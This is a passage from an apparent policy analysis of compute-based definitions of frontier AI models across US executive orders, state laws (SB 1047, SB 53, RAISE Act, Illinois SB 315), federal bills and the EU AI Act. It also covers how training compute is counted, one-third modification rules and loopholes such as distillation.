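Every frontier developer must publish a report, but developers do not have to state in it how much compute the model took or which tier they are in. A company that underestimates its compute, or decides that it built its model for a single purpose, may publish nothing, and neither the state nor the public would have an obvious way to tell it apart from a company that is genuinely exempt.

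## Where the 10^26 threshold came from and who has reused it

The figure of 10^26 operations entered American policy in October 2023 as a stopgap in President Biden's order on AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health.

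Compute appears later in the order, separately from the five features, where Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on their work on these models, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. The Secretary was supposed to define and regularly update the technical conditions for which models this duty covered. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

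The order contains no explanation of either figure. Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 as an illustration in their white paper of the same year, without recommending it. The order's rule for hardware does at least fit the number. Owners of large computing clusters had to report any with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster of exactly that speed would need

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

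to reach the model threshold. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed. At 40% the same run takes 29 days, so the order picked out clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month.

Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a model that could help with cyberattacks. The Secretary had to determine which models those were. Until then, the order treated a model as having such capabilities, without any finding that it was dangerous, if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described.

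### What the later laws left behind

The capability test in the interim rules decided very little on its own, so later legislators did not discard a working test. A model trained with 10^25 operations that could guide someone through making a nerve agent might have met the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but its developer had nothing to report. Developers did have to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, even harmless ones.

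The definition did, however, provide a standard for judging the threshold. If 10^26 missed dangerous models, the Secretary could see from the definition that it was too high and lower it. SB 53 instead uses the number to determine which models can count as posing a catastrophic risk at all, so within the terms of the main act, a dangerous model below the threshold is not evidence that the threshold is too high.

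None of the later texts discussed here kept the order's separate threshold for biological models either. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens of genetic sequence, takes about 1.8 × 10^23 operations to train by the 6ND formula. Its developer would have had to report it under the order, although that is less than a five-hundredth of the general threshold. The model would have been too small and too specialised to meet the order's own definition, so the biological threshold covered a kind of model that a test of generality misses.

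President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. By then, a state bill had already included the 10^26 threshold.

### SB 1047 and the price of compute

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to "covered models". As of that July, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), the bill defined these as AI models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, using computing worth over $100 million. Developers would have had to reasonably assess that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own chips or a large discount could not have avoided coverage by using its lower costs.

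A model had to meet both conditions, so the minimum size of a covered training run was 10^26 operations or the amount of computing $100 million would buy, whichever was larger. The two are equal when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price of computing then halves, a run has to exceed 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. If it falls to a tenth of the original price, the run has to exceed 10^27.

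A threshold that rises as prices fall can exempt increasingly capable models, because better algorithms also let developers get the same ability from less compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations in a year when that cost $80 million would have been exempt, even if it were far more capable than anything the bill's supporters had in mind in 2024.

Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would also have produced a new covered model, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. A state agency could have updated the compute figures after 2027 but not the dollar amounts.

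Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" performed by a large system.

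The complaint about small models implies that the bill covered too little, while the one about basic functions implies that it covered too much. The second complaint is weaker, because a developer trains a general model before anyone knows all its uses, and someone may later ask the model that answers a shop's customers for help with a pathogen. Deployment context suits rules for whoever deploys the model, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a developer should test for dangerous abilities before release.

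Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models is a good one, and Executive Order 14110, then still in force, offered a partial remedy in its separate threshold for biological models. He did not propose that or any other definition. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold, no provision for specialised models and no reference to deployment context. It isn't obvious why he accepted a scope he had found so unsatisfactory, but the lighter duties probably made the difference. A law that mainly requires companies to publish and report information promises less protection, so it is less likely to give the public a false sense of security.

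### New York's detour

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) built on SB 1047's definition. It defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The bill did not require a model to be general-purpose, so a weather model of that size and cost would have qualified.

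Unlike SB 1047, the bill also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer distilled it from a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the main threshold. The bill's definition of distillation covered supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

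This clause would have brought few makers of cheap copies under the bill's duties, which fell only on a "large developer". To qualify, a company had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's best model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but owed nothing, because it was not a large developer. The clause mattered mainly for leading companies, which could not have escaped the law by releasing only small models distilled from their large ones. It was still useful, since the bill prohibited a large developer from deploying any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

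Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after negotiating changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". This is hard to follow as a criticism of the definition, because the compute and cost tests were quite specific. The cost test was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration or the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. The phrase about similar capabilities was vaguer, but a legislature could have tightened it without deleting the whole clause.

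The amending bill passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will take effect on 1 January 2027. The text of the bill, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the old article and adopts California's definitions of foundation model, frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer almost word for word. This removes the cost test and the distillation clause.

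The change from compute spending to revenue removed some companies from the class of large developers and added others. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes it as narrowing the class. The hypothetical laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales does drop to the lower tier. But a company with $600 million in revenue that spends $70 million to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations is now in the upper tier, and the earlier version did not cover it at all. The amendment also gave basic duties to frontier developers of any size.

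New York kept some provisions of its own that affect scope. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited universities in New York for academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium. The legislature's first version exempted accredited universities anywhere, so universities in other states that trained a frontier model would lose that exemption under the later version if they made the model available in New York.

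The most useful difference is that large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office must publish a list of filers. From 2027, the public should at least be able to see which companies accept that they are in the upper tier.

### Illinois changes a verb

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind in July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, has the same definitions of foundation model and frontier model and the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law, but it defines "frontier developer" differently. California and New York cover a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power. Illinois covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of," such a model using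 computing power that meets the threshold.

Illinois's use of the present tense could matter to a company that gives up AI. A retail conglomerate that once trained a frontier model is a frontier developer forever in California, but in Illinois it can argue that it no longer trains anything. Taken literally, though, the present tense would exclude every developer on the day a training run finished, which is usually before the model's release, when the duty to publish a report applies. A court would probably read the words as describing what kind of company it is, which might still allow the conglomerate to stop being covered after some years.

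Illinois also omits the reference to intention. Suppose a company begins a training run that it plans to take to 2 × 10^26 operations, and the partly trained model causes a serious incident at 4 × 10^25. California's definition of a frontier developer clearly covers the company because of its plan. In Illinois, the company could argue that it has not yet used enough computing power to meet the threshold. The word "initiates" weakens that argument, since it would have no purpose if coverage began only after the threshold was passed. Both states also define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so even in California it is uncertain whether the partly trained model counts as a frontier model.

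A sentence in the Illinois act encourages frontier developers, without requiring them, to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. This reflects the possibility that the threshold misses something, but the provision is modest because it is voluntary and addresses only companies that also have a model above the threshold.

The same definition has greater consequences in Illinois than elsewhere. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the act as the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the revenue test puts the wrong company in the upper tier, that company has to pay an auditor as well as publish a framework.

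### Two federal bills

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of a wide-ranging federal law (for background, see DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). On 23 July they and four other House members introduced a narrower bill developed from it, the FRONTIER Act. Both texts adopt the states' definitions of foundation model and frontier model with only small changes, but they differ from the states and from each other in how they select companies.

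| Tier | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No revenue test | Over $50 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | No revenue test |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the preceding 36 months |
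| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | No such tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the preceding 36 months |

The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), sets a revenue floor even for the lower tier. A laboratory with no sales would therefore have no duties as a frontier developer, unless interest on its savings counted as revenue. This is worse than in California, where such a laboratory at least has the basic duties.

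The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with this case better. It removes the floor for the lower tier and counts spending for the others, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, though their illustrative figure of $1 billion was for a single year. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI would become a large frontier developer once its revenue over three years passed $50 million. The bill measures both amounts on the first day of every month, so the change could come within weeks of a successful launch, while the state laws allow a wait until January.

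Spending is also a better test for the retail conglomerate. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, its run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs about $120 million. Unless it spent at least $880 million on other AI work in the same three years, it stays in the lower tier, however much its shops earn. But it is still hard to decide what belongs in an AI budget. The bill counts any spending attributable to AI development, training, security or evaluation, so if a car manufacturer controlled a chatbot start-up, the manufacturer's work on self-driving would count towards the start-up's total.

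The federal rule on affiliates may have a loophole. The state laws cover companies that control one another "directly or indirectly". The federal texts omit those words and define an affiliate as an entity that, through an intermediary, controls another, is controlled by it or is under common control with it. Read literally, this definition covers a parent that owns its AI subsidiary through a holding company but not one that owns it directly, so the direct owner's revenue and spending do not count. The omission is surely a drafting accident, but a company with billions at stake might well rely on it.

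The FRONTIER Act also widens the definition of catastrophic risk by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop or release. A criminal gang that used a model to build a tool for shutting down a power grid could therefore bring the model within the definition, even if people directed every step. California's definition probably doesn't cover that case.

The bill would let a new official in the Department of Commerce raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Executive Order 14110 had no such restriction. If distillation or better algorithms made models below 10^26 dangerous, the official could not lower the threshold to cover them, and Congress would have to act.

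### Would federal law displace the state definitions?

Neither text has displaced existing law. The June draft remained a draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees on the day it was introduced, and the page listed no further action as of early September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

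If the bill did pass, the state definitions would probably remain law but have little effect. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

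SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California could argue that its obligations are not "new". The sponsors evidently disagree, but courts start from the words of the statute. California's whistleblower protections might survive in any case, since they do not concern transparency, audits or incident reports. They depend on the definition of frontier developer, which would then still have a use.

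The earlier draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the FRONTIER Act, says the draft's preemption drew substantial criticism. The newer bill limits preemption to the subjects it regulates and preserves generally applicable laws and rules about how people use AI.

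### One definition in every law

Companies benefit from a uniform definition. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major frontier developer in the world. Such a company needs only one estimate of training compute and one revenue figure to determine its status under all three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model as emerging. Shared wording also lets a court ruling in one state guide developers in the others.

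The states have standardised the coverage threshold, where differences would burden companies least. A company's lawyers check whether it is covered once or twice a year, but incident-reporting deadlines affect its daily operations. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Only Illinois requires audits. A leading developer that already keeps separate procedures for three states could also have handled New York's distillation clause, since it knows which of its models it distilled. Companies close to the threshold have a stronger case for uniform rules, because they have fewer lawyers and are less sure whether they are covered.

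Despite these savings, reusing a definition risks repeating the same mistake in every law. The table below applies the successive American definitions to four hypothetical models. The last column covers SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the Illinois act and both federal bills, which all classify the models the same way.

| Model | Executive Order 14110, interim rules | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | Later state and federal texts |
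|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sequences only, 1.8 × 10^23 operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Weather forecasting only, 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| General-purpose, 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Distilled from a frontier model, 8 × 10^24 operations, $8 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

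Leaving out the weather model is an improvement, since nobody fears a catastrophe from it. Leaving out the biological and distilled models is more worrying. At least one earlier text covered each of them, but no later text covers either. If legislatures had kept different definitions, one state's law might have covered a dangerous model that another's missed. Given how far these laws reach, coverage by one state would often have been enough.

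A uniform definition also spreads any over-inclusion to every state that adopts it. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Without a cost test like the one in SB 1047, every one of those that meets the generality test will be a frontier model in all three states, including many that are cheap and ordinary by then. To prevent this, all three legislatures would have to amend their laws, and each has a reason to wait, because the first to amend gives up the uniformity that made the definition attractive.

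New York and Illinois could have reduced both risks by adopting California's definition and adding to it, for example with a clause for distilled models or a lower threshold for biological models. These additions would have changed nothing for companies already covered, and the extra burden would have fallen only on developers of the added models. This seems better than complete uniformity, provided the additions are as easy to apply as California's definition.

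The federal executive has gone back to testing for dangerous capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, which uses classified benchmarks of a system's cyber capabilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". The order sets no compute figure, so a small model could qualify if it is very good at breaking into computers. The test does not cover biological weapons, and developers cannot check their own models against it because the benchmarks are classified. That secrecy is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, which is how Crowell & Moring describe the order, but a statute that punished companies on the same basis would be vulnerable to a challenge under the vagueness doctrine.

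## Which computation counts, and who answers for a modified model

A compute threshold can determine a model's status only if the law specifies which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate practice material with an older model, and 3 × 10^24 on an early run that it abandons. Pre-training and reinforcement learning total 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. Including the practice material raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and also including the abandoned run raises it to 1.4 × 10^25.

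### What goes into the total

The AI Act's presumption depends on the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111 extends this to activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the European Commission's guidelines say providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that directly updates its parameters. The Commission did not attempt a complete list of such methods because they change quickly.

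This broad count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. To check a model against the 10^23 FLOP threshold that usually marks a general-purpose model, a developer counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters.

| Computation | EU, towards 10^25 | SB 53, towards 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
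| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Unclear |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Unclear |
| Exploratory research that only teaches the researchers something | Need not count | Probably does not count |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | Need not count | Probably does not count |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Need not count | Probably does not count |
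| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

Synthetic data is material that a model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten and keeps them private, it should count the computation behind all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. It can leave out the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, which the Commission thinks may be indistinguishable from other public data. That justifies the exclusion for a developer that collects other people's chatbot output from the web, but not for one that generated the data itself. The developer in the example could apparently publish its practice material, deduct 2 × 10^24 FLOP and drop back below the threshold.

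The Commission's list does not name reinforcement learning, but the compute used to update the model's parameters clearly counts. The compute used to generate the model's attempts at the tasks should count too, since the attempts contribute to its capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data. Generating attempts can take more compute than learning from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from one takes about six, so a model that learns from one attempt in ten uses roughly 20 operations per parameter on generation for every six on learning. Providers can leave out the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts.

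Failed runs are harder to classify. The Commission excludes exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, but does not mention a large pre-training run that goes wrong. If the developer restarts from scratch, the abandoned run contributes only lessons for its staff, so excluding it fits the general rule. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the computation up to that copy counts because it contributed to the final model. A developer might also train five versions from different random starting points and release the best. By the Commission's reasoning about the 100 samples, all five runs should count, though a developer could reply that four added nothing to the model it released.

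Neither law counts the computation used to answer users, because that isn't training, but further training after release can count. The Commission treats anything the provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run, before or after release, as development of the same model, and tells providers to keep monitoring the total computation. This is consistent with recital 111, which covers computation only up to deployment, because each updated version has its own deployment and the extra training comes before it.

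### Estimating by hardware or by architecture

The European Commission accepts any method of estimation that the provider judges accurate to within 30%, and describes two. The hardware-based method works from the use of computer chips:

C = n × L × H × U

Here n is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak they achieve on average. For 30,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 100 days at 40% of their peak, the total is:

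C = 30,000 × (8.64 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

At 38% utilisation, the total would be about 9.8 × 10^25 operations, so a difference of two percentage points determines whether this model exceeds the Californian threshold.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the number of operations in each. For large language models that use all their parameters on every token, this reduces to the 6ND formula. Both methods count every operation equally, so using less precise arithmetic does not lower the total.

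The methods can give different totals. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the operations per parameter per token from six to eight. A hardware estimate may include this extra third, but 6ND does not. The Commission lets providers leave it out, but SB 53 has no such exclusion. A model with a count of 8 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU's rules could therefore reach about 1.07 × 10^26 operations under a literal reading of SB 53.

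The 30% margin also matters near the threshold. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP is within the margin even if the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25. The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainty, so the Commission can at least check whether the estimate was reasonable. California's definitions include neither a method nor a margin, so a developer just below 10^26 has no official standard for its estimate.

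### California's modification clause

In the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, the total includes computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. This stops a company from staying below the threshold by training in stages. If it trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then updates it four times, using 1.5 × 10^24 each time, the fourth update brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26 and makes the result a frontier model.

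The clause does not mention synthetic data. The words "shall include" set a minimum, so California could argue that a model "was trained using" all the computing used to produce its training data. A developer could answer that generating data comes before training, and that the legislature named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not data generation. The developer's reading seems closer to the text, but it produces an odd result. The computing used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning counts, but it might not count if the same attempts were saved and used for fine-tuning a month later.

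California's law is also unclear about models modified by a second company. "The developer" could mean whoever modifies the model, in which case the original training run counts towards the total even though another company paid for it. But a frontier developer must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and must itself have "used", or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the technical specifications for one. A modifier can argue that only its own computing counts towards this requirement. California can reply that the specifications include the modification clause, which adds the original run. New York adopted almost the same wording, so the question will arise there too.

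### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this criterion does not apply to the original provider.

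If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed amount. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

The fallback can be far stricter than the rule it replaces. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this figure can use up to 10^26 FLOP before it meets the criterion. A modifier that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it meets the criterion at one-thirtieth of that amount. This gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure, but the original provider may prefer to keep it secret.

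A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission justifies this by saying that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. It expects few modifications to meet the criterion for now, but more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

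Before applying the percentage, one must establish who modified the model. Many customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface, sending their data to the original provider, which runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, so these customers may not count as modifiers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later set of answers from the AI Office also relates responsibility to the level of modification and to operational control.

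It is less clear who is responsible for modifications below the one-third threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes. Orrick therefore advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and indemnities into their licences. This is difficult for open-source models, because a provider whose licence restricts modification can lose its exemption from some of the Act's documentation duties. It would also be harsh to hold a company responsible for changes a stranger made to its openly published weights.

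Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications add up, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. The problem is greater when each modification comes from a different company. If three companies each add 30% to the compute behind the model they receive, the last version has taken about 2.2 times the original compute (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), but no company has exceeded a third of the compute behind its starting model. If "the original model" means the first one in the chain, the second company has added 39% of the original compute, which exceeds the one-third threshold.

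A modified model can pass the systemic-risk threshold without anyone acquiring the duties. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, because the guidelines count the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds on. But the addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the modifier is not a provider under the indicative criterion, and the original provider's model stayed below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could still find that the modification changed the model significantly, since the criterion is only indicative.

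### Two modified models

A hypothetical firm, Alder, takes a model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own training. Its share is

(2 × 10^25) / (9 × 10^25) ≈ 22%

which is below the EU line. Alder is therefore presumably not a provider, while the original company keeps its duties for the systemic-risk model it supplied. This changes if the original company keeps its compute secret and Alder has no means of estimating it. Alder's 2 × 10^25 is six times the fallback for systemic-risk models, so it would become the provider of one.

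Under California's law, the total compute for Alder's model is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold and arguably makes Alder a frontier developer. If Alder is not one, the model may be a frontier model with no frontier developer, since the original company used only 9 × 10^25 and Alder only 2 × 10^25. Nobody would then have to publish even the basic report. That is an awkward result for a transparency law, and California could use it to argue for adding the two companies' compute together.

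That reading would cover too many other firms. A start-up that used 10^21 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 would also become a frontier developer, although it did only a tiny fraction of the total computation. Only the requirement that the person itself "has used" enough computing power clearly prevents this. Alder therefore has the better argument on the text, but a cautious firm in its position might still comply, particularly if its revenue is below $500 million, since it would then have only the basic duties.

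Another firm, Birch, adds 1 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 2 × 10^25. That is 50% of the original computation, so Birch meets the EU criterion. The original model was above 10^25 FLOP, so unless its provider has rebutted the presumption, Birch is now the provider of a systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission. In California, the total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is less than a third of the threshold, so neither company has duties under SB 53's definitions.

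Only Birch becomes a provider in the EU, even though Alder did twice as much training, because Alder's original model had taken more than four times as much compute as Birch's. The European Commission defends a relative threshold on the ground that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a given amount of extra data takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters, so a fixed threshold would mainly affect those who modify large models.

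The rule's outcome therefore depends on how much data the original developer used, but not on the model's size. If the number of parameters stays the same, it cancels out of the 6ND formula, and the share of compute equals the share of tokens. Training on two trillion further tokens takes 40% of the original compute for a model trained on five trillion tokens, but only 13% for a model of the same size trained on 15 trillion. The modifier does the same work in both cases but becomes a provider only in the first. The rule measures how much a model's training has grown, which is a reasonable proxy for how much the model has changed but a poor one for how dangerous it is.

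### Loopholes and the current texts

Some techniques make a model more capable without taking it over a compute threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four: fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and using more compute when the model answers. The paper predates the EU guidelines and SB 53, and compares Executive Order 14110, the AI Act and the vetoed SB 1047.

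Fine-tuning was a loophole mainly in American law. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, and SB 1047 would have counted it only for models already above the threshold. A developer could therefore have stopped just short of 10^26 operations and called the rest of the training fine-tuning. SB 53 closes this loophole for a company that modifies its own model, and the EU's cumulative count also closes it. Alder's case shows that the loophole remains partly open when another company takes over the work.

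Pistillo and Villalobos did not want to count all fine-tuning, because developers do it constantly and usually at less than 1% of the cost of pre-training. They proposed counting it only above 15% of the original compute. According to the scaling law they use, reducing a model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement they could distinguish from chance, requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

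times the compute, an increase of 14.4%. Alder's 22% is above this level but below the EU's third. The figures are not in direct conflict, since a detectable improvement need not be a significant change. But Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved a language model's performance with only 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute, so no percentage guarantees that a smaller modification is harmless.

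Model reuse, which includes distillation, is the widest loophole in the current texts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can reduce the compute needed for a given ability by up to about 90%. Some of their evidence comes from small language models and game-playing agents, and they acknowledge that few of the experiments were designed to measure savings, so the figure may not hold for today's largest models. They suggest either covering every model distilled from one above the threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for reused models.

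Neither the EU nor California adopted these suggestions. The EU guidelines expressly exclude the compute used to train the stronger model, but they count the compute used to generate its private outputs for the student. If a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student and 1 × 10^24 to generate those outputs, the total is 3 × 10^24, even if training the stronger model took 5 × 10^25. SB 53 probably excludes the stronger model's training too, because a student trained on another model's answers is not a modified version of that model.

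The EU may have a partial remedy when one company makes both models. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. If a company trained a large model and sold only a distilled version, the Commission might therefore regard the two as one systemic-risk model. This reading is hard to reconcile with the exclusion in the guidelines' annex, which applies even if the stronger model "coincides with the concerned model". Under the AI Act, a distilled model that matches the most advanced models also has high-impact capabilities regardless of compute, an alternative test that California lacks.

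In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parameters to an existing model and trains the larger result, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Both laws appear to stop a developer from counting only the new training. The EU guidelines expressly include the compute used to produce the weights a developer starts from, and SB 53 probably treats expansion as a material modification when the same company trains both the original and the expanded model. Expansion still saves compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at between 20% and 76%, and would therefore lower the thresholds for expanded models. But any improvement in training methods saves compute, and setting a separate threshold for each technique would soon become unworkable.

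The remaining technique is to use more compute each time the model answers, such as by having it produce many solutions and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would add the equivalent training compute to the model's total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as one trained with 10^26. The EU and California count the compute used in the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but not the compute it later uses to answer users.

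Such a rule would be hard to apply, because the same model can use very different amounts of compute on different requests. Its legal status could depend on a setting that a customer chooses or, for an open-weight model, on how much an outside user is willing to spend. Pistillo and Villalobos note that developers have some reason not to exploit the gap in a mass-market product, since every request would cost more. That cost is less of a deterrent to someone who needs only a few very good answers.

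## Whether unreleased models are covered

A model can exceed a compute threshold long before any customer can use it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Some models are never released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The strongest model in the world at any given time is therefore quite likely to be unavailable to the public, and a legal category that began only at release would not cover it.

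The EU and California attach consequences to different stages of a model's life:

| Stage | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer plans a run above the threshold | It must notify the Commission, at least if it means to release the model | No duty yet |
| The main training run begins | In the Commission's view, the duty to assess risks begins | The company becomes a frontier developer |
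| Training passes the threshold | The model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities | The model becomes a frontier model, perhaps only when training ends |
| Staff use the model | This sometimes counts as placing on the market | Large frontier developers must manage the risks and report on them to the state |
| Outside testers try the model | This probably does not count as placing on the market | This is not deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model |
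| Customers get the model | All the duties apply | The developer must publish a report on the model |

Most of the disagreement is about the EU column, because the AI Act excludes research but also imposes duties that seem to begin during the research stage.

### The case for leaving unreleased models out

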